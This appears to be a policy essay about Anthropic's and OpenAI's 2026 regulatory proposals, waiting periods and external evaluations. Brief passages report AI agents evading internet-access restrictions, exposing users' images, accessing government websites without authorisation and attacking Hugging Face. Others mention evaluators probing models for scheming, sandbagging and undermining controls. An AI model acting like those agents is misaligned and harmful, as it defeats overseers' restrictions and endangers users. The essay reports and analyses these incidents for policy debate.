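*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) added that auditors would stage cyberattacks on a company to test how well it protects its model weights.

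Amodei's proposal was much stronger than the draft bill that had leaked six weeks earlier. The draft let evaluators certify their own qualifications, while Amodei now wanted the government to license them. The draft let a court block a model only if the danger was imminent. Amodei now wanted the government to be able to block any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", as long as officials followed a defined administrative process. This power would extend to models that a company used only internally, which would largely address Calvin's complaint about internal use.

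Cimino said some ideas were too new for the draft, which may explain why it had no speed limit. But the FRONTIER Act had already included licensed evaluators in July, so Anthropic probably changed its mind about them because of the criticism.

Amodei also reversed the draft's approach to state law. He wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. In his view, companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every AI law. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both positions. How far Amodei's position on state law departs from the October draft depends on which areas he would exclude, because the draft had also left some areas to the states.

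Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supported the first three principles on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He had doubts about the fifth because researchers do not yet know how to measure these risks well, so officials would have to make disputed judgements about which models to block. He still preferred that to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. But he would rather limit how much computing companies may use for AI research, since inspectors can count it.

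### The delayed training run

Anthropic had already started to slow down in some ways. It delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

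The Straits Times reported that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number means little without knowing how many of the issues were serious. Deutscher reported that Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and to replace software from outside suppliers with its own. It had good reason to distrust outside software. According to Mowshowitz, security testers had got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages in October through flaws in other companies' products.

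Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that it would put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought that figure slightly too low. Both could be right, because a delay can hurt Anthropic's business while hardly slowing the progress of AI. A competitor that starts training six weeks earlier may have the better model for six weeks, and Anthropic can lose customers as a result. But Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, so the January run should produce a better model than the November run would have.

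### Fourteen days, or 60 to 90

Amodei suggested that the law should set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it. He committed Anthropic to a shorter version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes the promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, "we will not apply that model to research" on improving later models' abilities. During those two weeks, Anthropic can still use the new model for other work and older models for research.

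This last freedom greatly reduces the effect of waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's current model lets its researchers work at twice their unaided speed, and a new model would raise this to 2.4 times. During a 60-day wait, they would do 120 days' worth of unaided work with the old model, instead of the 144 they would have done with the new one. After the wait, they would need ten days with the new model to do the missing 24 days' worth, so the wait would set them back ten days. A 14-day wait would set them back a little over two.

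These losses add up over many models because each model arrives later than it otherwise would have. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the total using a model of AI progress built by Lifland's group. The table shows its results beside Lifland's.

| What the wait delays | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
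| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

All these figures come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of a wide range. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the results are far short of an extra year or two.

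Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reached a similar conclusion by simpler arithmetic. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, and that all progress would stop during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. Even the longer waits would therefore give Amodei his extra year only if research stopped completely during them, which he has not proposed.

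Häggström's main objection was moral. He thinks somebody who may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, so Anthropic should not make the longer wait depend on a law. Amodei has a reasonable answer on the 60-day wait. In the invented example, it would delay each new Anthropic model by ten days while rivals lost no time. After six models, Anthropic would be two months behind where it could have been, which might be its whole lead. That answer will not persuade Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should consider abandoning the project altogether.

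Anthropic's choice of 14 days rather than, say, 30 is harder to explain. Its scaling policy gives the company 30 days to publish a risk analysis of a new internal model that its reports must cover. If both periods start together, Anthropic can begin using the model to build its successor 16 days before the analysis is due. A 30-day wait would have let outsiders read the analysis first, but it would have delayed each model in the example by five days. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

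Lifland also disagreed with the essay more broadly. His group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, which Amodei rejects, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### The December reply

In early December Amodei replied on X to another critic, an advocate of strong AI safeguards who had argued that Anthropic did not in practice support the regulation it favoured in public. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), contains a full translation of the reply. Amodei strongly disagreed. He promised that Anthropic would support the five principles from his November essay, and described his work on AI laws since 2024 to show that the company had been consistent.

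He admitted more about the leaked draft bill than he had in October. Like Cimino, he said congressional offices had wanted the text. He added that he told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show the company was serious. He said Anthropic then made two mistakes: it packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, which made it easy to misread once it leaked, and the text was too broad on preemption. He had not read the text himself. He wrote that the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility.

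EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported Amodei as saying the team had gone beyond its intended task. The full text reads less like an excuse, because he says he approved the work and does not accuse the team of exceeding its instructions.

### His account of SB 1047

Amodei began his history with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. He wrote that Anthropic agreed with many of the ideas behind it but soon concluded that it would almost certainly fail if every large AI company opposed it, and they all hated it. For several weeks, while running a company of 500 people, he spent hours a day reading the bill, talking to other companies about their concerns and drafting alternative versions. He wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. He also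 tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition and thought he had nearly succeeded. One investor made what Amodei called a mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

The public record supports the outline of this story. In July 2024 Anthropic told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would support the bill if he amended it. Wiener accepted several of the changes in August, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

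The record fits less well with Amodei's claim that Anthropic was simply trying to get the strongest bill it could. One change Anthropic requested barred the state from suing a company over poor safety practices before they caused harm, unless the danger was imminent. Anthropic defended this change on its merits, not only as a concession to the bill's opponents. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state should mostly punish bad results. That view was defensible in 2024, but it was Anthropic's own, so the safety advocates who objected to it had not necessarily misunderstood the politics. The October 2026 draft also required an imminent danger, although by then Amodei thought the dangers were much clearer.

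Nobody can test his belief that the original bill had no chance of becoming law, but it is plausible because the weaker version failed too. That failure also lets advocates say that they gave up the stronger text for nothing. Newsom vetoed the bill even though Elon Musk, who ran the young AI company xAI, publicly supported it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

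Amodei also partly blamed the safety community for the lasting alliance against regulation that Anthropic spent 2025 and 2026 fighting. He thinks advocates unintentionally helped create it by pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause on social media. This may be partly true, but by his own account the companies already hated the bill far more than most legislation, so they had reason to organise whatever advocates wrote online.

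He described those two years as mostly defensive. Anthropic fought several attempts to override state AI laws and funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against AI regulation. He said SB 53's author had to settle for less than Anthropic wanted so that a second large company would at least stay neutral. He credited the law with letting Anthropic promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

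EconoTimes reported that some people on social media thought Anthropic's approach might put open-source competitors at a disadvantage, and that David Sacks had warned of the burden on smaller companies and independent developers. Amodei wrote that while working on SB 1047 he had studied the economics of regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. He concluded that it happens in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense. The waiting period, at least, should burden small developers very little, because it applies only to much more capable frontier models. The cost of licensed testing would depend on which companies a law covered.

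### What changed between October and December

In October Amodei had said only that the draft bill "could have been handled better", but in December he identified faults in the document itself. Cimino had already conceded in October that the preemption language was "not precise enough", but "too broad" is a larger admission because correcting it requires limiting the clause's effect, not just clarifying its wording.

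Amodei also admitted that he had not read the draft. He called it a quick, practical exercise, not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a serious attempt, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, with the kind of effort he had once put into SB 1047. This makes it less likely that he deliberately asked Congress for a weak law. The episode also shows a failure of management, because the people who received the text could not have known how little attention he had given it. When the text leaked, Anthropic's spokesperson urged Congress to act on its policies, but in December Amodei said the text was not even meant to be a first draft or the start of a negotiation.

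He also wrote that Anthropic had argued for the same policy in private as it had published. His own admission contradicts this. The June framework had accepted only narrow preemption, and he now conceded that the draft went further than it should have. Anthropic may have intended to be consistent, but the policy it gave lawmakers differed from the one it gave the public.

Amodei did not concede Calvin's most serious charge, that the draft would have made dangerous models hard to block, and he defended the use of courts. He wrote that, in his experience, agencies with unlimited power to block a product often follow no disciplined process and approve things too easily. Agencies that have to justify their decisions, for instance to a court, tend to be stricter, so a law that looks lenient can be strict in practice.

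This argument has some merit, because officials who must give reasons are likely to look harder at the evidence. But the draft would have required the Commerce Department to justify only a decision to block a model. Officials could have avoided a difficult court case by doing nothing and leaving the model on sale, which gave them a reason not to block it. Amodei's argument supports making officials justify approvals as well as refusals. The administrative process in his November essay could include such a duty, but he has not said whether it should.

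He was not sure that Anthropic would write legislative text again. It might instead offer lawmakers a more informal framework to draw on for their own bills, and then support those bills or suggest changes depending on how well they fit his principles. This would avoid another leaked document that looks like a finished bill. Critics found the faults in the October draft by reading its exact wording, and an informal framework would give them less of that to check.

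## Whether rival companies followed Anthropic's lead

If Congress passes no law, the race to the top can work only through the other AI companies. Rivals have adopted several safety practices soon after Anthropic did, but the order of events proves little, because the companies may have been responding to the same outside pressure. A case is good evidence for Amodei if the rival adopted the practice after Anthropic, gave something up to do so, and had no better reason than Anthropic's example. Better reasons would include a law, an incident that alarmed the whole industry, or an adviser who was urging the practice on every company.

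### Safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable document, the Preparedness Framework, three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic, both companies tied stricter safeguards to dangerous abilities that they named in advance. OpenAI's promise could have cost it revenue, because the company said it would not release a model unless its safeguards had brought the risk down to "medium" or lower.

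The resemblance is close, but Anthropic was not the only influence. The nonprofit now called METR had helped develop the idea of such policies and promoted them to the whole industry the same month Anthropic adopted one. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and OpenAI responded by describing a framework it was still writing. Anthropic probably helped by turning the idea into a document competitors could read, which made it harder for them to call such a policy impractical.

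Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul. There, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Much of the industry had therefore adopted Anthropic's most demanding commitment, at least on paper. Signing placed few constraints on a company, since it chose its own limits and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them. Two governments organised the agreement, so it is weak evidence that market pressure works. The agreement was closer to what Anthropic had meant by a "race to the top" in 2023, when it hoped companies would compete under a shared rule.

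In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is the reverse of a race to the top, because the most careless company could lower OpenAI's standards. But Anthropic had put a similar warning in its policy six months earlier, so OpenAI may have copied the escape clause along with the rest of the design. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it made its duty to delay depend on its rivals. It had signed the Seoul promise too, which is hard to reconcile with its current policy.

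Frameworks published since then tell us less about imitation, because California and the European Union now require large developers to have them.

### Biological safeguards and outside testers

Two months after Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers, OpenAI added strong biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's framework already called for these safeguards once a model became capable enough, and both companies' models were approaching that point at about the same time. OpenAI might therefore have added them without Anthropic's example, even though they cost money and annoy customers.

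Rivals have not matched Anthropic's strictness, and some use that strictness as a selling point against the company. Amodei expects customers to push companies towards responsible practices, but customers push for looser safeguards whenever they notice the inconvenience of a safeguard more than the danger it prevents. For example, a biologist whose harmless question Claude refuses has a reason to try a competitor.

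OpenAI had a longer history with outside testing. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company had used independent testers since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Some GPT-5 testers could read the model's written reasoning, which helped them spot scheming or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI offered to pay its testers regardless of what they found, but it had to approve anything they published. It also gave several groups early versions of its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

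Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in 2025, VentureBeat reported. METR later assessed several companies together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored AI. So when Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, his competitors already knew how to work with outsiders, and several had worked with the same evaluators.

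### Altman's promise, and what OpenAI delivered

Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September 2026. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face that summer, which explains why Altman offered some form of scrutiny; he had good reason to do so whatever Anthropic did. But the "employee-like access" he promised was Anthropic's idea, so Anthropic's example is the best explanation for the form his offer took.

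Ten days later OpenAI said it would let outsiders assess models during training, but named no partner and set no terms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. On 16 November it introduced four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce would spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire would study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

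Apollo Research, the fourth partner, gave the fullest account of its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The group said that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The table compares that arrangement with METR's work at Anthropic in October.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
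|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data and records |
| What the company may remove from reports | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about removals | Whether they affected its findings | How they affect its conclusions |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's assessors could not read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI had not approved in advance approached Apollo, even with concerns about a dangerous model, Apollo would have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI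 answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that it had not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the promise. If the accord was the real reason, a political agreement influenced OpenAI more than competition did. Anthropic could still claim some indirect credit, since Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his.

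Anthropic gave METR better access, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions limit how much a competitor or a legislator can learn from the example.

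### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI began the next exchange when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record on a measure of how well its models predict text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Models learn to predict text during pre-training. They process it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and perplexity measures how uncertain a model's prediction of the next token is. At a perplexity of 2, the prediction is on average about as uncertain as a guess at a coin toss. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

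Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear when OpenAI's loss reached about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers stop at a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI better, for instance with a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. The full passage appears in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but Pachocki wrote that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern, and he linked to Amodei's September essay. The link is unusually direct evidence of Anthropic's influence. It suggests that Amodei persuaded people at OpenAI, but not that OpenAI feared losing recruits or customers. OpenAI also wasn't copying an existing Anthropic practice. Anthropic had released other figures in *Measurements for understanding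 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its AI research is now done by AI, but not its pre-training loss.

Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a general policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the post appeared only hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI can hardly have invented the policy in that time, particularly since Pachocki had already proposed the main mechanism.

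OpenAI also revealed that it had paused the training and testing of its most capable model in September, two months before Anthropic announced its own delay. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a report on the Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays TechCrunch's account of the reasons. In one incident, an AI agent got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI said the pause had seriously hurt its competitive position. No other restraint by a rival in this record involved as great a sacrifice, but OpenAI's own accidents explain it better than Anthropic's example does. According to the report, OpenAI's proposal also had few details and no role for government, whereas Amodei wanted a law.

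### Kaplan's answer

On 30 November, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already said that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was "responding in kind".

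In the clearest case of one company following another, Anthropic followed OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed valuable information, outsiders asked why Anthropic had not, and Anthropic did so twelve days after OpenAI, though no law required it to. Staff at METR had publicly encouraged other companies to follow OpenAI, so advisers may have had some effect, but Kaplan named OpenAI's disclosure as his reason. The episode supports Amodei's belief that a good example puts pressure on rivals, and it shows that a company other than Anthropic can set that example.

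Kaplan agreed that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight and was eager to work on shared measures, but he had reservations about using loss for the limit. Loss doesn't capture the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

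Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 180, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.5, and the second seems to have passed a limit that the first has only just reached. Measuring loss per character would remove this particular problem.

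A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) wrote that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being dangerous. They still thought a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down.

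Kaplan said each company could adopt the limits on its own. That could matter legally, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Constantin reported that Amodei wanted a waiver for such coordination.

### Microsoft and Moonshot

The draft code of conduct that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026 probably owes little to Anthropic. It resembles Claude's constitution, but OpenAI's Model Spec does too, so Microsoft had more than one example to work from. Like everyone else, Microsoft also had that summer's AI break-ins to react to.

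The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of a model it released in October, which reduced the model's hacking ability. This is real restraint by a company with little reason to please American safety researchers. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos may have made the danger more vivid, but Moonshot did not copy Anthropic's solution, which relied mainly on classifiers. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave classifiers out, so Moonshot needed a protection that stays inside the model.

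### Cheap practices and expensive ones

The practices that spread most widely were easy to adopt. Companies wrote frameworks, admitted some outside testers and published measurements. OpenAI followed the same pattern on a smaller scale with its embedded assessments, adopting the parts it could control and leaving out free conversation with staff.

Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-controlled companies is the best test of whether rivals will copy an expensive practice, because no law or adviser was pushing every company towards it. Amodei says Anthropic is still the only frontier company with such a restriction, more than a year after introducing it. His theory is especially weak for sacrifices of this kind, because customers Anthropic turns away can go to a rival, which then has more revenue to lose by copying the ban.

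Even so, a commitment that requires little at first can require much more later. In 2023 OpenAI's framework included a "Critical" level of danger that no model was near. In September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level for hacking, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards. If Anthropic's example influenced the original framework, Anthropic deserves a little of the credit for those safeguards. But a company facing such requirements can also rewrite its framework, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

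The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In December 2025 Anthropic still had a C+, while OpenAI had risen to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. Most other companies received about a D. Anthropic's closest competitors may have been catching up with it, but two gradings five months apart cannot show why. No company, including Anthropic, scored above a D in either edition for its plans to prevent a loss of control or other existential disaster, so rivals had no good example to follow in that area.

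Theoretical work on AI races gives reasons to expect that companies will be slow to adopt safety practices that delay their work. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and more care makes it slower. In the model, the danger can rise when there are more teams or when teams mind losing to each other more. It can also rise when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it would have to give up to win.

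That last result is relevant to the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have just published. The figures could help the companies agree on a limit, but until they do, each can see more clearly how far ahead or behind it is. The model applies only in part, because it has one winner and no customers, employees or laws that could reward a careful team. Amodei's argument depends on those rewards, and the Chinese sales ban suggests they are too small to make rivals give up substantial revenue.

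### Whether being first mattered

Amodei says that the race to the top works better for the company in front. The timing of these cases gives that claim little support. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Anthropic's models, yet OpenAI published its framework within three months of Anthropic's. In September 2026, when Anthropic was much closer to the front, Altman promised within a day to match it. That was faster, but OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and making a promise takes less time than writing a framework. OpenAI took another nine weeks to announce a weaker version of what Altman had promised.

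METR builds no frontier models, but it helped shape the first frameworks, and by November it had access to Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI's models. An organisation can evidently influence the leading companies without competing with them, at least once they are willing to listen. There are too few cases to isolate the effect of being ahead, which would require comparing how quickly rivals copied equally expensive practices when Anthropic led and when it was close behind.

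Being first probably mattered more in Congress, where Anthropic's announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities helped persuade Representative Trahan to back the FRONTIER Act. A company several months behind could have published an equally honest report, but lawmakers would already have heard about the danger from someone else.
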